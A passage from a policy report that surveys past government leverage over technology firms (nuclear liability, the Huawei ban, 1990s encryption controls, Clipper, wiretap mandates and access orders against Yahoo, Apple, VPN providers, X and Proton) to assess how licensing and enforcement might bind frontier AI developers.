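Critics doubt that the nuclear model would transfer well to AI. A release of radiation is easy to recognise, but insurers and developers could argue for years over what counts as an AI incident, a difficulty that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favours the comparison with nuclear power but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. That makes premiums hard to set, though in 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission had no reliable way to estimate accident damage either, and Congress chose an arbitrary figure.

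A more immediate problem is that insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found that exclusions were increasing, and that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but not catastrophes. By September 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) was proposing government help to build a market for AI insurance. Allen wants insurance to speed up AI adoption, which suggests that it might not restrain developers much.

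Developers could insure each other, as reactor owners do. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards and review incidents. The pool would be small, and with ten developers, each would have to promise almost $1.6 billion to match the reactor owners' shared layer. Anthropic could afford that amount, which is under 5% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but a smaller developer might not be able to.

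The cap is a harder problem because it can remove the financial reason to take a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is $500 million, so a developer liable for all the damage would take the precaution. If the law capped its liability at $16 billion, the developer's expected saving would be only $80 million, and it would do better to skip the precaution. Its insurer would make the same calculation, because it would not pay for damage above the cap either. Compulsory insurance is therefore a good way to compensate victims of moderate accidents, but it protects poorly against the largest ones unless a regulator also requires the precaution.

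### Britain removes Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's mobile networks. In January 2020 ministers decided to limit its share of the new 5G networks to 35%. The United States then restricted Huawei's access to chips, and British officials judged that this would make its future products less reliable. In July ministers banned new purchases from the end of the year and told operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by 2027. They estimated that their decisions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT, the largest operator, put its own cost at about £500 million.

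The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* later gave ministers the legal power to enforce the ban by issuing an operator with a "designated vendor direction", which restricts its use of a supplier's equipment. The minister must judge the direction necessary for national security and proportionate to its aim (*Security of public electronic communications networks and services*, 2021). In October 2022 ministers sent directions on Huawei to 35 operators. The directions kept the 2027 deadline but gave operators until the end of 2023, almost a year longer than first planned, to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks.

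An operator that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day if it continues, as City A.M.'s *Telecoms firms to face hefty fines under new Huawei laws* reported when the bill reached Parliament. BT's revenue was about £21 billion, so the larger fine could have reached about £2.1 billion. Complying would have cost BT £500 million, which was cheaper if BT thought it had more than about a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum fine. The daily fine would have been a weak deterrent, because it would have taken more than 13 years to add up to the cost of complying.

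The directions applied to the network operators that bought from Huawei. Britain had little power over Huawei itself, but the operators' masts, exchanges and subscribers were all in the country. Much of the cost came from replacing equipment that already worked, which is a reason to set conditions before a technology spreads.

### Whether a licence would bind an AI developer

Four conditions helped these governments, though Britain managed with fines where the Americans relied on permits.

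| Condition | Submarine cables | Reactors | British telecoms | AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input under state control | Access to the coast | Fuel, at first | Radio spectrum | Partly |
| Asset fixed in place | Cable and landing station | Plant | Masts and exchanges | Data centres, but not weights |
| Skilled inspector | Security agencies and auditors | Nuclear regulators and expert panel | Telecoms regulator | Possible, at a price |
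| Revocable permit | Yes | Yes | Mainly fines | No general licence |

Private companies make the chips that AI developers need. A government can restrict exports and refuse permits for data centres, which gives it some control over supply. But it does not own the chips the way the Atomic Energy Commission owned reactor fuel, and a developer that cannot get a permit in one place can look for capacity elsewhere.

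Data centres are as fixed as power stations, but the weights of a large model would fit on a few portable drives. A developer that took them abroad would still need computing capacity there, and would still owe for whatever it had leased at home. It is therefore in a weaker bargaining position than a company with no assets in the country, but a stronger one than Google was in with a cable already on the seabed.

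Setting up an AI inspectorate depends mostly on funding and recruitment. The NRC has a budget of about $1 billion, nearly all of it from fees. An AI inspectorate with a quarter of that budget would cost each of ten developers $25 million a year, a trivial amount for the largest of them. Hiring would be harder, because the same developers pay very high salaries to the people it would need. In 1956 congressional staff advised against a separate nuclear safety agency mainly because it would struggle to find qualified people, and Ofcom, Britain's telecoms regulator, had to recruit specialists for its new security powers.

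The United States does not require a permit to train or release a model, and a law that did would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. Reviewing applications could also take too long. The backers of the Pacific cable applied in 2017, and Google signed the final agreement more than four years later, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete. To shorten the wait, the FCC let Google operate the Taiwan link for six months under a provisional security agreement in April 2020. An AI regulator could similarly allow a limited release while it finished its tests, as long as it was willing to end the release if the results were bad.

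## Encryption controls and wiretap duties, 1991–2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits, can read it. Banks and armies had used it for decades. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt email. Police and intelligence agencies feared that their wiretaps would stop working. No American law prevented people from encrypting whatever they liked, and most companies that sold encryption did not depend on government funding. Over the next nine years, the government used purchasing, legal mandates and licensing to respond, with very different results.

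### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a common cipher with a 56-bit key. Officials worried that criminals would buy it, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed a replacement that would let police decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use the replacement and recalled the original boxes. The government agreed to buy many of the new ones, which sold for more than $1,000 each. Blaze, who worked in AT&T's research laboratories, recalls the episode in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

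The replacement contained the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. It relied on key escrow, meaning that government agencies kept a copy of the key to every chip. Attorney General Janet Reno chose the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to hold the keys, according to EPIC, a privacy group. The system worked like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key. Each agency held one share of that key, and neither share was any use alone.
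2. For every call, the two chips agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which scrambled the conversation.
3. The chip sent a 128-bit access field along with the call. The field held the serial number, the session key locked with the permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that reveals errors or tampering.
4. Police with a court order recorded the call, read the serial number and asked the agencies for both shares. They could then unlock the session key and listen.

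Nobody outside government had to use the Clipper chip. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) made the design a federal standard, and officials hoped government agencies' purchases would establish it in the private market too. Companies could also export Clipper products freely, unlike other strong encryption.

A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a valid access field, but in 1994 Blaze found that a 16-bit checksum was the only real test of validity. The checksum had 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random fields until one passed. The caller could then use the NSA's strong cipher while sending a field that was useless to the police. NIST (1994) replied that no other technology offered both secure communications and lawful wiretaps, and that private use was voluntary.

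Blaze doubts that the flaw caused Clipper to fail. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, while software could encrypt on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. Criminals had no reason to buy a phone whose calls police could decrypt, and honest buyers had to trust a secret cipher and a store of keys that spies would want to steal. Only AT&T made a full product with the system, which was defunct by 1996. The government's order had persuaded one supplier to change its product, but private customers, who were the bigger market, didn't want it.

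Encryption also hindered the police less than they had feared, at least for a while. Blaze reports that investigators encountered it in six of 3,194 American wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. That count leaves out any cases where investigators didn't request a wiretap because they expected encryption to defeat it.

### The wiretap law of 1994

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, *Public Law 103-414* (1994), requires telephone carriers to design their networks so that they can pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to officials with legal authority to listen. This lawful-access duty applies to the whole network before any particular investigation begins.

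Congress also authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment they had installed by the start of 1995, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. A carrier that cannot carry out a court-ordered wiretap because its network lacks the required features risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to the FCC's *Consumer Guide*. That is at most $3.65 million a year, which a large telephone company could easily pay. But the court can also order the carrier to fix its network by a set date, and defying that order is much more serious than paying a fine.

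The Act exempted private networks and information services such as email and websites. Carriers did not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they had supplied the encryption and held the key. These exceptions gave internet and software companies little reason to fight the bill.

Carriers were supposed to comply by October 1998, but they argued with the FBI for years over what their equipment had to do, and the FCC postponed the main deadline to June 2000. By the end of 2003 the FBI thought it might need another $204 million. The inspector general reported in 2006 that neither the FBI nor the FCC knew what share of carriers complied, because nobody had a full list of carriers. That year an appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to extend the duty to broadband companies and many internet telephone services. Carriers bargained over the technical details, the timetable and the cost,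 but they did not leave the country or withdraw their services.

The wiretap systems later became a target. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large carriers. That November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests, from which Beijing could learn whom American investigators were watching. The intrusion also let China "geolocate millions of individuals", according to officials quoted in a senator's letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). The wiretap systems made the break-in more valuable, though it is not clear that they made it any easier.

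In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the FCC ruled that the 1994 Act already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, according to its later *Order on Reconsideration*. The agency also proposed new cybersecurity rules. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Biden officials argued that basic precautions, such as prompt software updates and better protection for administrators' accounts, would have made the attack far harder.

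The ruling lasted ten months. On 20 November the FCC, now under Republican control, voted 2–1 to rescind it. The FCC (2025) said the ruling had misread the Act and the proposed rules would not work, and it pointed instead to its cooperation with carriers. The carriers' trade associations welcomed the vote in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). Carriers must still build the wiretap systems, but the FCC leaves much of the protection of the surrounding networks to their judgment. Safety rules for AI developers could create a similar weakness if they gave inspectors a permanent connection to model weights, because a thief might use that connection too.

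### Licences for strong encryption

Washington's strongest lever over encryption was the export licence. Until 1996, the State Department's munitions list included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits alongside weapons, as the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 a machine that cost about $250,000 found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours, and at that rate it would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

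In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. Companies could now export 56-bit products, but only if they submitted plans to develop products with key recovery, a new name for key escrow. The administration had failed to spread key escrow by buying phones that used it, and was now using a licence condition instead.

The controls changed what companies sold. Blaze writes that the threat of prosecution under arms-trafficking laws discouraged companies from putting strong encryption in their products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) cites a 1996 government study which found that the controls might have kept American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Some companies also sold the weaker export version in the United States to avoid maintaining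 two versions. The weak settings outlasted the rules, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-strength keys from the 1990s.

Companies also disliked not knowing whether they would get a licence. In September 1998, a committee advising the president complained that routine approvals had taken less than a week in 1995 but now took 30 days and often 90, because the FBI and the NSA each reviewed them (findings reprinted in Hoffman and colleagues). Germany could take two or three months to license a new product, but German companies knew the licence would come, so they could promise delivery before they had it. American companies could not, and foreign buyers sometimes allowed only 30 days for bids. An AI developer with customers waiting might similarly prefer a slow review with clear criteria to a faster one in which officials could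 refuse approval without explanation.

### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech, and that the First Amendment generally prevents officials from requiring permission to speak. A district judge agreed.

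On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld that judgment by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It also objected that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court. A licensing system with clear criteria and quick appeals might have fared better in court.

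The court soon withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a rehearing. Another federal court, in Washington, had upheld the 1990s rules. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes them as struck down, which overstates how settled the outcome was. The Sixth Circuit agreed with the withdrawn opinion in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but AI companies would have a harder time arguing the same for model weights, since people cannot read weights as they read code.

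By then the administration had loosened its export controls. In December 1998 it allowed exports of any key length to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and made strong encryption much easier to export for banking, health care and online commerce in 44 countries. Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere after a single review, as WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* explains. The lawsuit probably helped, but Congress was also considering bills to relax the controls, and foreign companies were already selling strong encryption.

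### How the work moved abroad

The export rules covered American technology and help, so a company could avoid them by getting foreigners to write its encryption abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company in California, did this openly. It first sold weak products to its Japanese subsidiary, which combined them with Japanese encryption. In January 1999 it opened a subsidiary in Brisbane after months of talks with the Commerce Department, according to American Banker's *Australia deal sets stage for RSA encryption parley* (1999). RSA hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had written a free encryption package, and promised to use no American technology or staff in the exported products. Tech Monitor reported that RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said the company could not otherwise compete abroad with rivals such as Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company.

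Network Associates, which had bought PGP, used the freedom to publish to get around the export rules. It printed PGP's source code, and a Swiss company, cnlab Software, built a product from the printed text. Network Associates' European subsidiary then licensed and sold the product. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption*, Commerce Department official William Reinsch complained that the plan defeated the government's aims and hinted at an investigation, but conceded that it was legal if the company had supplied only published code.

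Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, was more cautious. In May 1997 it planned to sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company founded by former Soviet rocket scientists, according to CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997). Sun owned 10% of Elvis+, and its lawyers thought the plan was legal. The Commerce Department spent at least nine months investigating whether Sun had given the Russians technical help. Sun held the product back during the investigation, partly because it sold many computers to the government and wanted to be a "good citizen", according to a Wall Street Journal article that EKR (1998) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Sun to hold Elvis+ export*. Government purchasing therefore helped restrain a company that the export rules might not have covered. That pressure did not stop Humphrey Polanen, the Sun executive behind the plan, from leaving to start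 a European company with the founder of Elvis+ and planning to employ much of its development team.

Other American companies bought foreign developers. In *International Cryptography*, Schneier mentions that Cylink acquired the Israeli company Algorithmic Research and that Entegrity Solutions acquired COST of Sweden. The buyers may have wanted the technology regardless of the export rules.

These companies kept their headquarters where they were and moved only a small part of their work. Moving that part was cheap when two good programmers could do it.

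### How much business the controls cost

Industry groups said the controls were costing American companies large sums. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 companies including IBM and AT&T, predicted losses of up to 30% of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected in 2000, according to *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996). Gillogly (1998) reports in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* that a study by the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, put the cost at $35 billion or more over five years. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, gives the study's upper figure as $96 billion, or $140 billion with the cost of a key escrow system.

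| Estimate | Controls covered | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Encryption | Up to $60 billion in 2000 |
| Economic Strategy Institute, without key escrow | Encryption | $7 billion to $19 billion |
| J. David Richardson, an economist | All American export controls | $10 billion to $40 billion |

Richardson's estimate of the cost of all export controls, cited in *Export Controls* (Elwell 2000), makes the $60 billion figure for encryption controls look far too high. Encryption controls alone could hardly have cost more than all export controls together, even allowing for the computer industry's growth in the late 1990s. The companies that paid for the larger encryption estimate wanted the rules repealed. Both encryption estimates were forecasts, and the government relaxed the rules before anyone could check either one.

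Lost sales also overstate the harm to the country, because the workers and money go into producing something else. Elwell puts the national loss at between 5% and 35% of lost exports. Even if all $60 billion had been exports, the country would have lost $3 billion to $21 billion. But a company deciding where to write its software cares about its own sales, so gross lost sales are the right figure to estimate when predicting relocation, even though the industry estimated them badly.

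The case of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is better evidence that the controls did real damage. German banks could not get strong encryption in American browsers, so they bought it from Brokat, which by 1998 had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption supplied at most 10% of Brokat's revenue, but Brokat had used it to win customers for its other software, and American companies lost those sales too.

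In May 1999, Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 foreign encryption products, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The count had been 656 in December 1997, but some of the apparent growth came from finding products that earlier searches had missed. An industry group that opposed the controls helped pay for the survey, and two of the researchers worked for Network Associates. Still, the survey shows that a foreign customer who wanted strong encryption could buy it from a non-American supplier. The Commerce Department still argued in 2001 that controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. That argument was reasonable for popular browsers but weak for customers willing to shop around.

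### Why telephone carriers stayed

The wiretap law applied to any company that carried calls in the United States. A carrier could not escape it by moving its head office or writing its switching software in Sweden, because its customers, lines and radio masts would still be in America. Its competitors had the same duty, and the government paid part of the cost. The export rules depended instead on where a product came from. RSA's subsidiary in Brisbane could legally sell a program that RSA could not freely export from California, and foreign rivals did not have to follow the American rules.

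Software is also easier to move than a telephone network, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two cases came from the product rather than the rule. A better test would have been a law requiring key recovery in all encryption sold in the United States, including encryption written abroad. The FBI's director supported such a law in 1997, but Congress never passed one.

A frontier AI developer would find it harder to move its work abroad than RSA did. Young and Hudson could write a security package from published algorithms, but building a frontier model takes a large research staff and data centres that cost billions of dollars. Even so, a safety rule that covered only models trained in the United States would give developers a reason to train their next models elsewhere.

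## Access orders to global technology firms, 2007–2026

By 2007 a few internet companies stored messages from people all over the world, and governments wanted to read some of those messages. Most governments controlled only part of a company's market. A company that received an order could comply, sue, withdraw a product from the country, or move some of its operations elsewhere, and several companies tried more than one of these.

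### Yahoo and the doubling fine

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. That November the government sent demands to Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers. Yahoo refused, arguing that the surveillance violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. In April 2008 a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, ordered Yahoo to comply.

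Yahoo appealed and kept withholding the data. The Justice Department then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, though the judge was less specific about the amount, according to Talking Biz News. ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* reports that the department wanted the fine to double every week. Yahoo gave in that May, before its appeal was over.

The doubling mattered much more than the starting figure. At $250,000 a day, the first week would have cost $1.75 million, which Yahoo could easily have paid. During the second week, the total would have passed a full year's maximum fine under the 1994 wiretap law. Four weeks would have cost about $26 million, and twelve weeks about $7.2 billion, which NZ Herald notes was Yahoo's revenue for 2008. The threat only had to be believable for two or three months, so it didn't matter that no judge would have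 collected trillions of dollars from Yahoo.

Yahoo lost its appeal on 22 August 2008. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014), which oversees American intelligence agencies, dates the first public version of the ruling to January 2009, but that version omitted Yahoo's name. Yahoo therefore bore the cost of resisting but for years got no credit for it from its customers. With the court's permission, officials also showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

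### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that the husband had used for work, but it did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off the erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let a computer enter passcodes.

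The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them carry out their other decisions, such as search warrants. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. Under that precedent, a judge considers how closely the company is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether investigators need its help.

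Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That was little work for a company of its size, but prosecutors around the country had other locked iPhones, and Apple expected them to ask for the same software. It argued that Congress had chosen not to impose such duties on companies like Apple in the 1994 wiretap law, so a court could not use a much older and vaguer statute to impose them. Apple also argued that code is speech and that the First Amendment prevents the government from forcing engineers to write code they object to. Prosecutors replied that nobody would read this code for its ideas, and that Apple had deliberately designed a phone that the government could not open even with a warrant.

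Apple won a similar dispute in Brooklyn on 29 February, when a magistrate judge in a drug case agreed that the Act did not allow such an order. On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outsider had offered another way into the phone. A week later it announced that it had the data and dropped the case, so the California judge never had to decide. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the FBI had paid $900,000 to get into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that some of the FBI's own specialists had not looked for outside help until shortly before prosecutors went to court.

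No appeals court has settled whether the All Writs Act lets a judge order a company to write code. An AI developer ordered to retrain a model could make Apple's free-speech argument. It would have more trouble arguing that the government can get what it needs elsewhere, because nobody outside the company can test a secret model without its help.

### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can send a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep the ability to help investigators. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company must not reveal that it exists. Officials still need separate authority to read anyone's data.

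Apple received a notice about iCloud, its online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' backups and photos, so it can give their contents to the police. Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting, keeps the keys on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data. The Washington Post reported the notice on 7 February 2025, and later that month Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain.

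Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection (ADP). That is true for new British customers, whose backups Apple can read, but Apple still encrypts 15 other categories of iCloud data so that only the user's devices can unlock them. In November 2026 it also had no deadline for existing British users to turn ADP off, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Withdrawing ADP cost Apple little, because the setting was free and most of its British business did not depend on it.

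According to Computer Weekly, a court document suggests that the first notice applied to everything that customers, including those outside Britain, stored in iCloud, and not only to British backups. The document sets out "assumed facts", which let judges hear legal arguments without the government confirming what it has done.

The US government objected to the demand. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something China would do. According to The Record, an existing agreement prohibits Britain and the United States from intentionally targeting the data of each other's citizens. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had backed down. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Britain had withdrawn the first notice but issued a second one, aimed only at "British users". Privacy International,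 a campaign group, complains in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that nobody knows whether this phrase means residents, citizens or anyone inside the country. The group is suing too, but its complaint is fair. American pressure seems to have protected Americans but done very little for Apple's British customers.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, dismissed Apple's first lawsuit in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. Apple filed another lawsuit in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data* (2026). Apple questions whether the 2016 Act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice intrudes on privacy more than its aim requires.

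On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Ministers had argued that merely confirming it would damage national security. The judges inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind some of the press reports, so criminals and spies would learn little from confirmation. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear arguments on that question in the first half of 2027. Until then, new users in Britain cannot turn on ADP, while Apple offers it everywhere else.

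### Australia's assistance law

Australia passed a similar law in December 2018, usually called the Assistance and Access Act. It created three kinds of demand:

- A technical assistance request asks a company for help, which it may refuse.
- A technical assistance notice makes a company use an ability it already has.
- A technical capability notice makes a company build a new one.

A company that disobeys either kind of notice risks a fine of about A$10 million, but officials cannot require it to create a "systemic weakness" that would endanger other users. Technology companies complained that the definition was too vague to protect them.

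Police forces reported a small number of voluntary requests and no compulsory notices in the first two reporting years. Companies may have cooperated willingly, or because a notice would follow if they refused. Secrecy rules make it hard to tell which. No large technology company is known to have left the country over the law.

Australian companies reported losing business. Fastmail, an email provider in Melbourne, told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that existing customers had left and potential ones had gone elsewhere. In an industry survey that year, many companies reported that customers were worried, and a sizeable minority reported lost sales. A 2021 study for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, warned of significant economic harm, but it also relied on self-reports from a small group of companies.

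These surveys are weak evidence of the size of the loss. Companies that disliked the law had more reason to answer, and the surveys could not show what would have happened without it. Fastmail's complaint is still plausible, because email customers can switch to a foreign provider in an afternoon. The law may therefore have driven away some customers but not the companies themselves.

### The VPN servers that left India

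A virtual private network (VPN) sends a customer's internet traffic through the provider's server, which hides the customer's internet address from the websites they visit. Many providers advertise that they keep no records. In April 2022 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered VPN companies to record customers' names, contact details and the internet addresses assigned to them, and to keep those records for at least five years. Violators could face up to a year in prison.

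ExpressVPN removed its Indian servers in early June, and Surfshark and NordVPN soon did the same. Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, followed in September, when the rule took effect for VPNs. All of them could keep their Indian customers. Several offered "virtual" Indian servers, which were in places such as Singapore or London but used Indian internet addresses, so a customer could still appear to be in India.

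Complying would have forced these VPN companies to break the promise they sold to customers, while moving meant little more than ending some server rentals. CERT-In maintained that its rule covered any company with Indian users, wherever its servers were. That was the right scope if the aim was to prevent relocation, but India could seize almost nothing from a foreign VPN company and could not easily arrest its managers.

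The government later found a better target in the app stores. Around the end of 2024, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after an official order. Both companies do a lot of business in India, and a VPN provider can't easily reach new phone users without them. If an AI developer had no local staff or property, a government could similarly target the cloud marketplaces that carry its models.

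### X and Starlink in Brazil

Brazil's dispute with the social network X was over orders to block accounts, not to decrypt messages. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes, who issued the orders, said the accounts were spreading attacks on democracy. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders censorship. On 17 August 2024, after Moraes threatened to arrest X's legal representative, X closed its Brazilian office but kept the service running.

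After X closed the office, Moraes had no manager to summon and little money to collect. He gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, and when it refused, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block the site. To cover X's unpaid fines, he also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Starlink objected that it had broken no order. The freeze also punished SpaceX shareholders who had no stake in X.

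Starlink at first refused to block X until its accounts were unfrozen, but it gave in on 3 September, about five days after the freeze became public. The sums were small for such a rich owner. Moraes eventually took about $3.3 million from the two companies' accounts to pay the fines and released the rest. But Starlink could not run an ordinary business in Brazil while its accounts were frozen, and it risked losing its licence.

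X took longer to comply. Brazil was one of its larger markets, with more than 20 million users, and a rival network, Bluesky, gained over two million users in the first days of the ban, most of them Brazilian. Three weeks after the ban began, X named a representative and started blocking the accounts. Moraes restored the service on 8 October, after 39 days, once X had paid all its fines.

### Proton's investment outside Switzerland

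In 2025, Swiss ministers proposed surveillance rules that would have applied to Proton, a Swiss company. Online services with at least 5,000 users would have had to identify their customers with a copy of an identity document or at least a telephone number. They would also have had to store some records of use for six months and help the authorities decrypt content, according to heise online's *Surveillance*. Bodoky's *SPTO revision* describes the six-month duty as applying only to services with more than one million users. Proton claims more than 100 million, so the duty would have covered it under either account.

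Proton announced in July 2025 that it was moving most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland, starting with Lumo, a new AI chatbot. It put Lumo's servers in Germany and described the move as an investment of more than €100 million in the European Union. Proton was also developing facilities in Norway, outside the EU, at a cost of 100 million Swiss francs, according to Tom's Guide's *Proton refuses to be 'held hostage' by controversial Swiss surveillance law*. It is unclear how far the two sums overlap.

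Proton kept its headquarters in Switzerland, and a spokesperson told the technology site TechRadar that investing in Europe did not mean leaving the country, heise online reported. The rules were only a proposal, so Proton's announcement was partly a lobbying tactic. But servers in Germany will not automatically come back if the proposal fails, so a government can lose investment over a rule it never adopts.

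The government retreated. It confirmed that the duty to remove encryption would not cover end-to-end encryption in messaging services, according to Internet Society's *Positive Development in Swiss Surveillance (VÜPF and VD-ÜPF) Framework Debate*. By February 2026 it had dropped the original draft and ordered an outside study of the likely effects, followed by a second consultation. Proton's threat to leave probably wasn't decisive, because it was one of many opponents, including Switzerland's IT trade association, several political parties and both chambers of parliament. TechRadar's *Proton CEO Andy Yen wins 2026 Liberal Award amid Swiss surveillance debate* reported that the second consultation was taking place in the autumn of 2026. In ICTjournal's *OSCPT* (2026), the head of the trade association still argued that the revision threatened trust and innovation.

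### Why some companies gave in and others moved

| Company | Country | Response | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo | United States | Sued | Complied after about six months |
| Apple | United States | Fought in court | The FBI dropped its demand |
| Apple | Britain | Withdrew a product and sued | Lawsuit pending |
| Various | Australia | Mostly complied, as far as anyone knows | Stayed, with some lost sales |
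| VPN companies | India | Moved servers | Kept serving Indian customers |
| Starlink | Brazil | Refused | Complied in about five days |
| X | Brazil | Closed its office | Complied after a three-week ban |
| Proton | Switzerland | Moved investment | Headquarters still in Switzerland |

None of these companies moved its headquarters. Apple removed one setting, the VPN companies stopped renting some servers, and Proton directed new spending elsewhere. X came closest to leaving a country, but it kept serving Brazilians until the court blocked it and returned as soon as it could. Companies usually prefer to remove whatever the order covers because they can then keep selling everything else.

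Lavabit, a small American email provider, could not withdraw a product and stay in business, because secure email was all it sold. In 2013 the FBI wanted the key that protected traffic to its whole service, to watch one customer, widely understood to be the leaker Edward Snowden. A judge fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until it complied. Its owner, Ladar Levison, handed over the key after two days and then shut the company down. A developer that sells access to a single frontier model would be more like Lavabit than Apple if an order applied to every version of that model, but most developers sell several models.

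The companies that moved easily had few fixed assets in the country. Proton fits this pattern less well because it owned infrastructure in Switzerland, but it began its move with a new chatbot, for which it had to choose a server location anyway. An AI developer also chooses locations for new data centres every year or two, so its existing data centres alone would overstate how firmly it is tied to a country.

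Seizing money and closing a market got the fastest results, at least in Brazil. The amount seized matters less than whether the company can operate without it, which is why a few million dollars was enough to make Starlink comply. Yahoo complied almost as quickly once the government asked for a fine that would keep doubling, although no one had seized its money or blocked its service. A court had already ruled against Yahoo, so it had little reason to doubt that it would have to pay.

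Apple's dispute with the FBI is the clearest exception. The United States was Apple's home and largest market, and Apple had enormous assets there that a court could have seized. But the government's power over those assets did little good because Apple had a reasonable chance of winning in court. The FBI also turned out to have an alternative.

Withdrawal also suited the British government better than it might suit a safety regulator. When Apple removed ADP, it regained the ability to read new British customers' backups, which was much of what ministers wanted. If a developer withdrew a model from Britain to avoid a testing requirement, criminals abroad could still use the untested model to attack British hospitals, whose security staff would have lost access to it.

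## Controls on chips, cloud computing and data centres, 2022–2026

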